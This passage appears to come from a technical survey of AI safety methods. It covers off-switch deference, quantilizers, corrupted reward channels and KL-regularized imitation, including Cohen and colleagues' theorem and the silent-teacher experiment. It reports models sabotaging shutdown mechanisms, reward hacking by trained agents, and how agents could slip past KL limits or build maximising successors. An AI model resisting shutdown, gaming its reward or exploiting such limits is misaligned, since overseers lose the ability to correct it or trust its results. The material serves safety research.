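In their main model of error, random noise affects how the human values each option, so she is more likely to choose the worse option when the two are close in value. Suppose the noise in each valuation has a standard deviation of 1, and the robot's best estimate is that the new action is better by 1 unit. If the robot is certain of this, it expects her to approve the action 76 percent of the time, so waiting is worth 0.76, while acting at once is worth 1. If its estimate has a standard deviation of 1, waiting is worth 0.91, which is still less than acting at once. With a standard deviation of 2, waiting is worth 1.26, so the robot waits,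 because it has more to learn from her judgement even though that judgement is no more accurate.

If asking the human takes any of her time, a robot that is certain of her utility never waits for her answer, even if she makes no errors, because her answer can't improve on what it would have done. An uncertain robot waits only if her answer is worth more than the time it takes.

Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned the human's utility from 30 noisy choices. The robot never deferred to her when it kept only a single best estimate of her utility, but sometimes did with each of three methods that also tracked its uncertainty. The theorem already implied that a robot with only a single estimate would never defer, so the simulations mainly show that rough approximations to Bayes' rule are good enough to preserve some deference.

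This kind of deference offers a designer limited reassurance, because it weakens as the robot becomes more certain about what people want. A robot that is confidently wrong has no reason to wait for a fallible human. Benavoli and colleagues also accept that their guarantees can fail if the human and the robot have different beliefs about the world, as in the file-deletion game, and leave that problem for later work.

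### Options that nobody can rank

People may also seem unreliable when they are only torn between goals. Suppose an overseer is judging two replies to a customer's complaint. One scores 3 for saving money and 1 for goodwill, and the other scores 1 and 3. If she has to pick, she may weigh the two goals a little differently each time, and so choose one reply today and the other tomorrow. A robot that assumes she has a single utility function will treat this inconsistency as error. According to the table above, if the robot is also certain of her utility, it will then never wait for her decision.

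Developers often train language models on forced choices, in which a person has to say which of two answers is better. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people answer that they can't compare the options. The robot then learns several utility functions, and the human keeps doing what she was already doing unless the new action is better on all of them. This resembles Bewley's unanimity rule, but the disagreement is between her goals rather than between probability distributions. If she makes no errors, no alternative to waiting for her decision is better on every utility function, whether or not the robot is certain.

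The paper concludes that safety requires incomplete preferences, but its theorems support a weaker claim. Forcing a person to choose between options she can't compare rules out deference only if the robot is certain of her utility. An uncertain robot may still defer to someone who looks unreliable. Letting people say "I can't compare these" is still worthwhile because it removes a source of false errors and seems easy to do.

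Elliott Thornley's *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) instead puts the gaps in the agent's preferences. The agent has preferences only between courses of events of equal length, so it has none between an early shutdown and a late one. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely its run is to be short or long. It can still prefer good work to bad, but delaying a shutdown does not serve its preferences.

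### Putting the off switch first

Benavoli and colleagues cite an experiment in which three models from 2025, Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models tested resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take priority over user messages.

No fixed, finite bonus for obeying a shutdown command is large enough to make the robot obey however much work it would lose. If the bonus is worth 100 and each task is worth 30, the robot obeys when shutdown would prevent three tasks and resists when it would prevent four. An infinite bonus would make the robot useless, because every option that included the bonus would have the same infinite value.

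Benavoli and colleagues therefore rank obedience first and let the robot compare options on the task only when they are equally obedient. Such preferences are called lexicographic, because a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then by their second. They depart from expected utility theory, which assumes that a large enough gain in one respect can make up for a loss in another.

When one goal has absolute priority, even a small probability of violating it can override everything ranked below it. As Benavoli and colleagues note, a robot that ranked "do not kill" first might refuse to drive anywhere, since every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. They think it is safer to put obeying a shutdown command first, because the command's meaning is clear and engineers can prepare for its effects, as airlines do by having a pilot ready to take over from the autopilot. This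 helps with a command the robot has already received, but a robot whose top priority also covered future commands could put all its effort into making its obedience slightly more certain and never do its work. The Golden Handcuffs agent would also be useless if L were infinite, because it can never completely rule out the loss and would defer at every step.

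## Quantilizers

The agents in the previous section limit the harm they can do by handing control to someone else. A quantilizer keeps control but does not pursue its proxy reward as hard as it could. It picks at random among the better actions that a trusted source, such as a human, might have taken. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety, proposed this design in 2015 to reduce reward hacking. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, gives the example of a system that is told to win money on the stock market and has no reason to avoid causing a crash.

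### One choice, step by step

A quantilizer needs a proxy reward, a fraction q, and a base distribution, which gives the probability that the trusted source would take each action. It ranks the actions by expected proxy reward and works down from the top until it has collected a total base probability of q. Then it picks one of the collected actions at random, in proportion to the probability collected for each.

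Suppose a program that manages a company's servers has to free disk space and earns one point per gigabyte freed. The base distribution describes what the company's administrators would do. The last three columns give the probability of each action.

| Action | Proxy reward | Administrators | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the customer database | 900 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Move old backups to cheaper storage | 400 | 3.99% | 39.9% | 99% |
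| Compress the logs | 200 | 16% | 60% | 0 |
| Empty the temporary folders | 50 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| *Average proxy reward* | | 73 | 280.5 | 405 |

When q is 0.1, the top two actions use up 4 percentage points, so the program takes the other 6 from compressing the logs. It then multiplies these probabilities by 10 so that they add up to 1. When q is 1, the program imitates the administrators. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser that considers only actions with nonzero base probability. In this example, when q is 0.0001, it already erases the database every time.

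A program can approximate this without listing every action. With q = 0.01, it can draw 1,000 actions from the base distribution, score them, and pick one at random from the ten highest-scoring.

### The bound on hidden cost

Let the hidden cost c(a) be the amount by which the proxy overstates the real worth of action *a*, and assume for now that it is never negative. Write D(a) for the action's base probability and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. The central guarantee takes two steps:

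1. An action that lies wholly inside the top fraction has Q(a) = D(a)/q. An action on the boundary has less than that, and the rest have 0. So Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action.
2. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions shows that the quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution.

Suppose erasing the database has a hidden harm of 1,000 and the other actions have none. The administrators have a 1 in 10,000 chance of erasing it, for an expected harm of 0.1. With q at 0.01, the program's expected harm can be at most 10, and here it is exactly 10 because the dangerous action has the top score. A maximiser would erase the database and cause the full harm of 1,000. The designer needs to know only that the administrators' usual behaviour has a low expected hidden harm, not which action is dangerous.

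Lowering q helps until, quite suddenly, it doesn't:

| q | Average proxy reward | Average real worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 | 73 |
| 0.1 | 280.5 | 279.5 |
| 0.01 | 405 | 395 |
| 0.001 | 450 | 350 |
| 0.0001 | 900 | −100 |

*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises this as an objection, describing the acceptable level of risk as a knob that seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly. A designer who sees only the proxy reward gets no warning, because the proxy reward keeps rising.

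How small q can safely be depends on how extreme the proxy's errors can be. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) discusses results on how selecting a smaller and smaller top fraction affects the true goal. Harder selection keeps helping if very large values of the true goal are more common than very large errors, but if the errors are more common, it stops helping and may eventually do harm.

### Maximin with a limited adversary

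The quantilizer is a maximin rule in which the worst case concerns the reward rather than the state of the world. A hypothetical adversary picks the hidden cost of every action after seeing the agent's probabilities. If the adversary could pick any costs, every action might be ruinous and the agent would have no reason to prefer one to another. So the designer assumes that the base distribution's expected hidden cost is at most *k*.

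The adversary does the most damage by putting all the cost on the action whose probability the agent has raised most, relative to the base distribution. If the agent takes action *a* with probability S(a), its guaranteed average is therefore

expected proxy reward − *k* × the largest value of S(a)/D(a)

Suppose the agent keeps that ratio at or below 1/q. To maximize its proxy reward, it should raise the probability of the top-scoring action to the limit, then that of the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. A quantilizer does exactly this, so for some q it has the best guarantee of any strategy.

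The best q depends on *k*. In the disk-space example, if *k* is 0.1, the best q is 0.04, which guarantees an average of 398.75. If *k* is 10, the best q is 0.2, for a guarantee of about 190. If *k* is 100, the program should just imitate the administrators, and even then the guarantee is negative. A designer who underestimates *k* will choose too small a q.

When *k* is 0.1, the worst hidden costs for the agent are 501.25 for erasing the database and 1.25 for moving the backups. With these costs, both actions are worth 398.75. An expected-utility maximiser that believed in these costs would be indifferent between the two, and could erase the database every time. Under expected utility theory, the quantilizer's random choice is permissible but never better than simply taking one of the best actions. The quantilizer departs from the theory because randomising protects it against the worst case,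 as it does for the player who tosses a coin to choose between two colours in Ellsberg's urn.

### When hidden effects can also be good

The bound assumes that the proxy never understates an action's worth. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, asked what happens without that assumption. In what Carey calls a *robust reward problem*, an action's real worth is its proxy reward plus a hidden reward, which may be positive or negative. The agent knows the proxy and has demonstrations from the base distribution, whose average hidden reward is at least −*k*. The idea is that a teacher may leave something out of the instructions but will then show it in the demonstrations. The best strategy depends on what the hidden reward can be:

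| Limits on the hidden reward | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| It never exceeds some maximum | A quantilizer |
| It never falls below some minimum | Imitation or pure optimisation |
| It has no limits | Imitation |

If the hidden reward can reach a positive maximum *m*, a quantilizer's guarantee falls by a further *m*(1 − q)/q, which is 9*m* when q is 0.1. This is because the administrators' good and bad hidden effects may cancel out on average, while the quantilizer may choose only actions with bad ones. Suppose emptying the temporary folders also prevents crashes, a hidden benefit of 20, and the administrators do this half the time, for an average benefit of 10. Their other actions could then add 10.1 to the average hidden cost, and *k* would still be only 0.1. A quantilizer with q at 0.1 never empties the folders, and its hidden cost could be as high as 101. Taylor had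 already found that quantilizers do poorly when ordinary actions tend to be either very good or very bad.

If hidden losses are limited but hidden gains are not, a quantilizer is never the best choice. Suppose no action has a hidden loss above 100. Taking the top-scoring action guarantees 900 − 100 = 800, while imitation guarantees about 73. For any strategy in between, the adversary can subtract 100 from the value of the actions the agent favours and hide a compensating gain in an action it neglects. Carey proves that the resulting guarantee is at best a weighted average of the other two, so it can't beat the higher one. If the hidden loss could be 1,000, pure optimisation would guarantee only −100 and imitation would be better.

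If harms and benefits are both unbounded, any departure from the base distribution can be disastrous. An agent that departs from it takes some action more often than the demonstrators did and another less often. The adversary can make the first enormously harmful and the second enormously beneficial, in amounts that cancel out in the demonstrations.

The first case seems to fit narrow tasks fairly well, since administrators who free disk space are unlikely to be doing great unnoticed good. It is a poor fit for an agent that runs a whole company, because much of what a good manager does has benefits that nobody has written down.

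Carey also shows why it isn't enough to add a bonus for human-like behaviour to the proxy reward and then pick the single best action. If the base distribution gives that action a tiny probability, the action can do huge harm that the demonstrations don't reveal.

### Corrupted rewards

Sometimes the reward signal is wrong, not just incomplete. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose observed reward differs from the true reward in some states. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading.

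They first proved that no agent can handle this without further assumptions. For every possible world there is a mirror world in which a true reward of *r* becomes 1 − *r*, and a different pattern of corruption produces the same readings. The robot can avoid the shower and bake cakes, for example, but it can't rule out that the cake readings are the false ones. Because the agent can't tell the two worlds apart, it behaves the same way in both, and its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step. Any agent's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent.

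Everitt and colleagues then assumed that only a small share *f* of states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high rewards are common. Under these assumptions, an agent that maximises observed reward can still have nearly the highest possible regret. A Bayesian agent that tries to infer the true reward can too, because it may settle on one reward reading that comes from a corrupt state.

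The quantilising agent visits every state, then picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least 1 − √*f*, where *f* is the fraction of states that are corrupt, and stays there. If 0.1 percent of states are corrupt, the threshold is about 0.97. The assumptions imply that at least 3.2 percent of states have an observed reward that high, so the agent has at most about a 3 percent chance of picking a corrupt one. Its average regret is at most about 0.06 per step, out of a maximum of 1.

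The outcome depends heavily on whether the agent randomises over actions or over states. Suppose one action leads to a good state and a hundred lead to the same corrupt state. An agent that picks an action at random will nearly always end up in the corrupt state, while one that picks at random between the two states will end up there half the time.

The researchers tested the agent on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was really worth 0, and one, two or four goal tiles were really worth 0.9. They compared it with Q-learning, a standard method that learns the long-run value of each action, and with a softmax version that chooses more randomly. These are the average true rewards over 100 runs of a million steps:

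| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The quantilising agent did much better on average, but its results varied widely from run to run. With a single goal tile and the theorem's recommended threshold of 0.8, it did little better than softmax. Choosing evenly between the goal and the corrupt tile would have earned about 0.45, so the agent must have ended up on the corrupt tile in most runs. The grid also broke the theorem's assumption that high rewards are common, since empty tiles were worth only 0.1.

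Everitt and colleagues treat random choice as a fallback when better feedback isn't available. If the robot can learn about the shower from elsewhere, such as by asking someone in the kitchen, it can compare reports and often work out the true reward. They prove that with enough cross-checking, an agent's average regret falls to zero, which quantilising can't achieve.

### Carey's experiments and later tests

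Carey's 2019 experiments used human demonstrations of three simulated tasks. In each, the agent received a proxy reward that differed from the real goal:

| Task | Demonstrations | Proxy reward | Real goal | What the optimiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper | 3,835 | How far the robot leans forward | Move forward without falling | Leaned forward and fell over |
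| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

Carey built each quantilizer by training a small neural network to imitate the demonstrations with the highest proxy reward. The optimisers used standard reinforcement learning on the proxy. The quantilizers beat the optimisers on the real goal in all three tasks.

The quantilizers compared much less favourably with plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer that imitated the top 1 percent of demonstrations did substantially better than an agent that imitated all of them, but using larger fractions gave little improvement. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey had expected them to do best in Video Pinball, the only task in which the theory gave them a guarantee. The guarantee held there because trapping the ball can only lower the real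 score.

One likely reason is the shortage of data. The top 1 percent is about 38 demonstrations in Hopper, but only nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball. The theorem applies to an exact quantilizer, and a network trained on four games is only a rough approximation of one. The results show that limiting optimisation can prevent some obvious exploits, but with three small tasks and five training runs for each quantilizer, they are weak evidence that it works better than imitating people.

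Later experiments on much larger models have mostly tested methods related to the quantilizer that favour high-scoring outputs without a sharp cutoff. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) introduced an algorithm that tunes how strongly a language model's outputs follow an imperfect reward, and found that this hedging reduced reward hacking with little extra computation.

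*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (November 2026) tested the idea on models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Without selection, the robot completed its task safely 43.8 percent of the time. Choosing at random among 75 candidate actions, with higher-scoring actions more likely to be picked, raised that rate by about 8 or 9 percentage points at good settings. Most of the gain disappeared when the choice was very random. No single setting gave both the most safe completions and the fewest rule violations under every kind of scoring error, and the paper calls the method a modest mitigation.

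### Repeated choices

The factor of 1/q applies to a single choice. If an agent makes five choices with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of actions can become 100,000 (10⁵) times as likely as under the base distribution.

Suppose a company keeps five copies of its database, and each week the administrators delete one with probability 0.1 to save space. If deletion has the top score, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 deletes a copy every week. The chance that all five are gone after five weeks rises from 1 in 100,000 to certainty, although no single deletion does much harm.

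The program can instead apply q once, to the whole five-week plan. The chance of losing every copy is then at most 1 in 10,000. But in a thousand-week plan, all the weeks would have to share the same factor of 10, so the program would behave almost exactly like the administrators.

Another reply assumes that the total hidden harm is the sum of the harm from each choice. Then applying q to each choice separately multiplies the total expected harm by at most 10, however many choices there are. The assumption can fail, as it does with the five copies, where nearly all the harm comes from the combination.

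A better method limits how much more often the agent visits each state than the administrators would. The administrators almost never reach the state "all copies deleted", so the agent can only rarely reach it too. In a Markov decision process with a finite number of states, a computer can find the best policy of this kind in polynomial time. The protection depends on the state description including everything relevant. If it recorded only this week's deletion, the agent could still delete every copy.

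### How much optimisation q allows

One objection is that quantilizing only restates the older idea of limiting how much an AI can output. On this argument, a quantilizer does about as well at its proxy goal as a perfect optimiser that may send only log₂(1/q) bits, give or take a constant. That is 6.6 bits when q is 0.01 and about 20 bits when q is one in a million.

One objection to quantilizers is that they are roughly equivalent to optimisers with a limited output. If each extra bit of description halves a strategy's probability in the base distribution, the best strategy that *n* bits can describe has a probability of roughly 2⁻ⁿ, so a quantilizer with a q of about that size will find something at least as good. Conversely, an optimiser can specify a fixed pseudo-random list of strategies and pick one by its position. About one strategy in 2ⁿ belongs to the quantilizer's top fraction,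 so a position number of about *n* bits is enough to pick one out. Safety researchers had already judged that limiting an AI's output was not a satisfactory safeguard, so according to this objection, quantilizers aren't one either.

However, the argument compares only proxy rewards, not hidden costs. It also relies on a base distribution over arbitrary strategies. When the base distribution is human behaviour, 6.6 bits can select one of about 100 things a person might have done. The same 6.6 bits could be far more dangerous if they could select any short program.

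The bound gives little protection when a quantilizer has to solve hard problems. If only one in a trillion human attempts at a problem would succeed, a quantilizer needs a q of about 10⁻¹² to succeed reliably, and the bound then allows a trillion times the base distribution's hidden harm. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects quantilizers to lose a lot of performance because they restrict all of an agent's planning, including the harmless parts, and doubts that they would be worth that loss.

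An agent can also avoid maximising by aiming for a moderate result. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes agents that try to keep an expected total within a target range. A disk-space program of this kind might aim to free 100 to 150 gigabytes, so it would have no use for the extra space from erasing the database. A quantilizer, by contrast, always prefers higher scores among the actions it considers.

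### Successors and power

An agent that only needs a good enough result might get it by building a maximiser to do the work. MIRI replies that a quantilizer usually won't do this if the action is very unlikely under the base distribution. If people hand a task to an unrestricted maximiser one time in a million, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most one time in 10,000.

That works for a program that tidies disks but not for one that writes software, because programmers often build optimisers. Nothing in the quantilizer's ranking favours a successor that also quantilizes. If a maximising successor would earn more proxy reward, building one ranks higher, so the quantilizer will build one more often than the people it learned from, by a factor of up to 1/q.

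A related worry is that quantilizers may seek power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) and Alexander Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), present results on power-seeking that apply to quantilizers, among other decision rules. Roughly, if an agent can reach many more outcomes by staying switched on than by shutting down, then for most goals these rules tend to choose an outcome that requires staying on.

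The result for quantilizers uses a uniform base distribution, which gives every outcome the same probability. If shutting down leads to one outcome and staying on leads to 99, this distribution avoids shutdown 99 percent of the time before any optimisation. If the base distribution instead comes from people who resist shutdown one time in 10,000, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 resists at most one time in 100. The result is therefore a good reason not to use a uniform base distribution, but a weaker objection to quantilizing human behaviour.

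### Where the base distribution comes from

The base distribution matters most when the proxy is nearly perfect but wrong in one place. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) proves that in a finite world where people regard no state as perfect, a proxy that is wrong about a single state can lead to catastrophe. In the paper's example, an agent controls two railway switches. The proxy agrees with human values for three of the four settings but gives the highest score to the fourth, which makes two trains collide, so an agent that optimises hard enough will choose that setting.

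Cross and colleagues see such results as a reason to build agents that limit optimisation, including quantilizers. But a quantilizer with a uniform base distribution over the four settings and a q of 0.5 would still cause a collision half the time. If the base distribution came from signallers who choose the fatal setting one time in a million, even a q of 0.01 would keep the risk to at most 1 in 10,000.

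*Embedded Agency* raises the questions of where such trusted distributions would come from and how to estimate their expected error. Nobody can list the probability of everything a careful signaller might do, so a designer will usually have to learn the distribution from examples. If the learned distribution assigns the fatal setting a probability of 1 in 1,000 when the true probability is 1 in 1,000,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may choose that setting 1 time in 10.

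## Staying close to a learned imitation of a trusted policy

Language model developers have long started with a model that predicts human text, then used reinforcement learning to increase its proxy reward. To limit reward hacking, many penalise the trained model for diverging from the original. This penalty protects people only to the extent that the original model is good at predicting what a trusted person would do.

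### KL regularization

The usual penalty is the KL divergence. For an agent's policy P and a base policy Q, it is

KL(P, Q) = the sum over all actions *a* of P(a) × log(P(a)/Q(a))

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose a program can archive old files or erase the database, and its base policy erases the database 1 percent of the time.

| Agent's chance of erasing | KL divergence from the base policy |
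|---|---|
| 1% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.14 nats |
| 50% | 1.61 nats |
| 100% | 4.61 nats |

A policy that always erased the database would have a divergence of 13.8 nats from a base policy that erased it one time in a million. The divergence would be infinite if the base policy never erased the database and the new policy had any chance of doing so.

In training, the model maximises its expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, where the developers choose β. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the common implementation usually gives the reward at the end of a response but applies the penalty at each token. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the ideal model's probability for each response is the base probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled. Without the penalty, the ideal model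 would produce only its highest-scoring response. If the reward is 1 for erasing the database and 0.5 for archiving it, the ideal model erases it 11 percent of the time when β is 0.2 and 60 percent of the time when β is 0.1.

A quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as under the base distribution. A limit on KL divergence is looser because it restricts only the average log of this probability ratio. An agent can raise an action's probability from one in a million to 1 percent, a factor of 10,000, with a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats. If the proxy mistakenly gives that action a reward of a million, the agent's average proxy reward rises by about 10,000. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are not very rare, a policy can get arbitrarily high proxy reward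 with almost no KL divergence from the base policy while being no more useful. The two reward models they tested mostly looked light-tailed. A designer can also rule out this failure by capping the reward.

### Close to the imitator, far from the human

Capping the reward doesn't help if the base policy is a poor stand-in for the person it imitates. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show how this can happen even when the imitation is very good.

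KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies. Training an imitator on human behaviour makes KL(human, imitator) small. Such training heavily penalises an imitator for ruling out something people do, but hardly penalises it for leaving a small probability on something they never do. A designer, however, wants KL(agent, human) to be small.

Suppose a human administrator never erases the database, the imitator does so 0.1 percent of the time, and the agent copies the imitator. Then KL(agent, imitator) is 0 and KL(human, imitator) is about 0.001, but KL(agent, human) is infinite. If the agent instead erased the database every time, KL(agent, imitator) would be 6.9 nats.

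### The theorem on novel situations

Cohen and colleagues prove that, for an ideal Bayesian imitator, more data does not remove all of these leftover probabilities. This imitator considers every policy that a computer could approximate, and it halves a policy's prior for every extra bit in the policy's program. It has watched trusted humans act for a long time. Then an event E happens for the first time, such as the company opening its hundredth data centre.

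1. For every model of the humans, the imitator also considers a variant that behaves identically until E happens and then pursues the proxy reward.
2. The variant's program is longer by some number of bits, *n*. These bits cover a test for E, a definition of the reward, a target for how much of it to earn, and a short search procedure.
3. Until E happens, the model and its variant make the same predictions, so no evidence can favour one over the other. The variant keeps at least 2⁻ⁿ times the model's posterior.
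4. When E happens, the imitator therefore gives at least 2⁻ⁿ of its belief to variants that now pursue the reward. An agent that does the same departs from the imitator by at most *n* bits, or about 0.69*n* nats, over the whole rest of its run.

Whenever a simple event happens for the first time, there is a policy that earns nearly the maximum proxy reward from then on and stays close to the imitator. If *n* is 30, its KL divergence from the imitator is at most 21 nats, however long the agent runs. This holds even though the humans would never have acted this way. The agent can also copy the imitator until a suitable event happens, which leaves its whole KL budget available at that point.

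The safety proof for the pessimistic agent of 2020 relied on similar copies of the world. Here the copies are of the human, and they let the agent stop behaving like a human with only a small penalty.

The theorem implies danger only if earning nearly the maximum reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues assume that it is, because a capable agent might get the most reward by taking control of how people assign it. The theorem also gives only an upper limit on how far the agent must depart from the imitation to earn that reward. A divergence budget well below that limit might still hold the agent back, though it would also restrict useful departures from human behaviour.

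The amount of training data doesn't appear in the bound. More data helps only because simple events occur during training, so the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe. This benefit grows very slowly, since even very late steps, such as step 10^100, are easy to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, and therefore more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of steps.

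That proof has a practical gap, because the simple event it relies on may not happen until long after the agent's run ends. Ordinary experience is better evidence. For example, the paper notes that developers of self-driving cars have enormous datasets but keep encountering road conditions that nobody has recorded before.

Replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, another common measure, would be worse. A limit on this distance caps how much probability the agent can shift between courses of action, and the agent gains most by shifting all of it to whatever earns the most reward. With a limit of 1 percent, the agent could do something catastrophic nearly 1 percent of the time, even if the base policy perfectly copied a human who would never do so.

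### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral-8x7B, then a nearly state-of-the-art model for predicting text. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the unmodified Mixtral model played the student. A second model, DistilBERT, rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received this rating as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

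Unmodified Mixtral was also the base policy. The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token, as developers usually do, but could not find a setting that worked. Either the penalty stopped constraining the agent once it found a high-reward strategy, or the agent never learned much. They instead gave the agent a strict KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and DistilBERT scored each empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. Because empty replies are short, the agent could collect many of them, and it switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. It used most of its budget in the first few turns. After that, staying silent used almost none, because Mixtral predicted that a silent conversation would stay silent. With 10 nats, the agent tried the same thing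 with moderate success.

In pairwise comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the base model's teaching to the 10-nat agent's 85 percent of the time and to the 20-nat agent's 89 percent. When the conversation was twice as long but the total budget was the same, the 10-nat agent was silent about as often as before and the 20-nat agent was silent more often. A low average divergence per token therefore gives little assurance that an agent will behave well in a long conversation.

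Ten nats is enough for an agent to always do something that the base policy would do in only one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from real people than from Mixtral, as the theory predicts. Their guess is reasonable, but they could not measure the distance from real people.

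The researchers also acknowledge that the experiment leaves one step of their argument untested. The argument needs policies that nearly maximise the reward to be simple because they can be described as "whatever earns the most reward", but silence is simple to describe without mentioning the reward. The experiment supports the rest of the argument, in which an agent finds a simple behaviour that the imitator hasn't ruled out and incurs a one-time penalty for adopting it. The researchers did only seven training runs and discarded one because the agent had learned too little.

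### What later work found

The paper describes all leading language models of its time as KL-regularized. Many developers have since dropped the penalty, at least for tasks where a program can check the answer. *DAPO* (2025), a training system for models that reason at length, omits it because such models have to end up very different from the model they started as. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) lists several other studies that got better performance without it.

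When the reward comes from another model, a KL penalty evidently helps in some settings, but a designer can't rely on it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to score well with a weaker judge model, then graded the results with a stronger one. The model hacked the reward in much the same way with no penalty as with four penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. But in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), models trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that one training method tended to produce reward hacking mainly when the penalty was small. None of these studies tests the theorem, because none looks at what a model does after an unprecedented event.

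In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) steered training away from sharp peaks in the reward, where a small change to the model changes its score a lot, and got better results than with a KL penalty. They argue that a proxy reward is more often wrong at such peaks. With their method, training could still settle in a broad region where the proxy is wrong.

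Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied which exploits training amplifies. Korbak's formula implies that two responses with the same reward should keep the same relative odds as in the base model, so training should neither favour nor suppress a wrong answer that a faulty checker accepts. They trained a tiny model, without a KL penalty, on 64 multiplication problems, using a checker that accepted one wrong answer to each problem alongside the right one. When the accepted wrong answer was different for every problem, the share of accepted answers that were wrong fell from about 13 percent to 2.5 percent. When it was the same for all 64 problems, the share averaged 16 percent, although half the runs ended below where they began. At a higher learning rate, the share rose sharply in all ten runs. An exploit that works everywhere is thus more likely to survive training than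 one that works in a single case, which fits the silent teacher's behaviour.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL limit but changing the imitator. They use a design from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which applies the 2020 agent's pessimism to models of the human instead of models of the world.

The imitator ranks its models of the human by posterior probability and keeps each model whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that model and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the human to choose.

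Suppose a program has three models of an administrator, and a novel event has just happened:

| | Posterior | Archive | Compress | Erase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Model C | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *Bayesian imitator* | | 0.684 | 0.306 | 0.01 |
| *Pessimistic imitator, α = 0.05* | | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |

An agent regularized to the Bayesian imitator can always erase the database if its budget is 4.6 nats, but no finite budget is enough for an agent regularized to the pessimistic imitator. The pessimistic imitator asks for help 10 percent of the time. If α were 0.005, it would also consider model C. For every action, at least one of the models it considered would then give a probability of 0, so it would always ask for help.

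If α is below δ times the prior of the true model of the human, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true model always stays in the set of models the imitator considers. While it does, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the human would. Any agent within a given KL budget of the imitator is therefore within the same budget of the human, which is what the designer wanted. The reward-seeking variants in the theorem no longer help the agent, because adding a model to the set can lower the minimum probability the models give an action but never raise it.

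A Bayesian imitator could close the same gap by giving those variants a prior of zero. But its designer would have to know in advance what the human would never do, and learning from examples is supposed to make that unnecessary. Taking the lowest probability avoids this requirement, but sometimes leaves the imitator without an answer.

### The cost in human time and computation

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the imitator asks for help less and less often. If you cube its probability of asking at each step and add up the results for ever, the expected total is finite. It is at most

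(number of actions) × (24/*w* + 12) / α³

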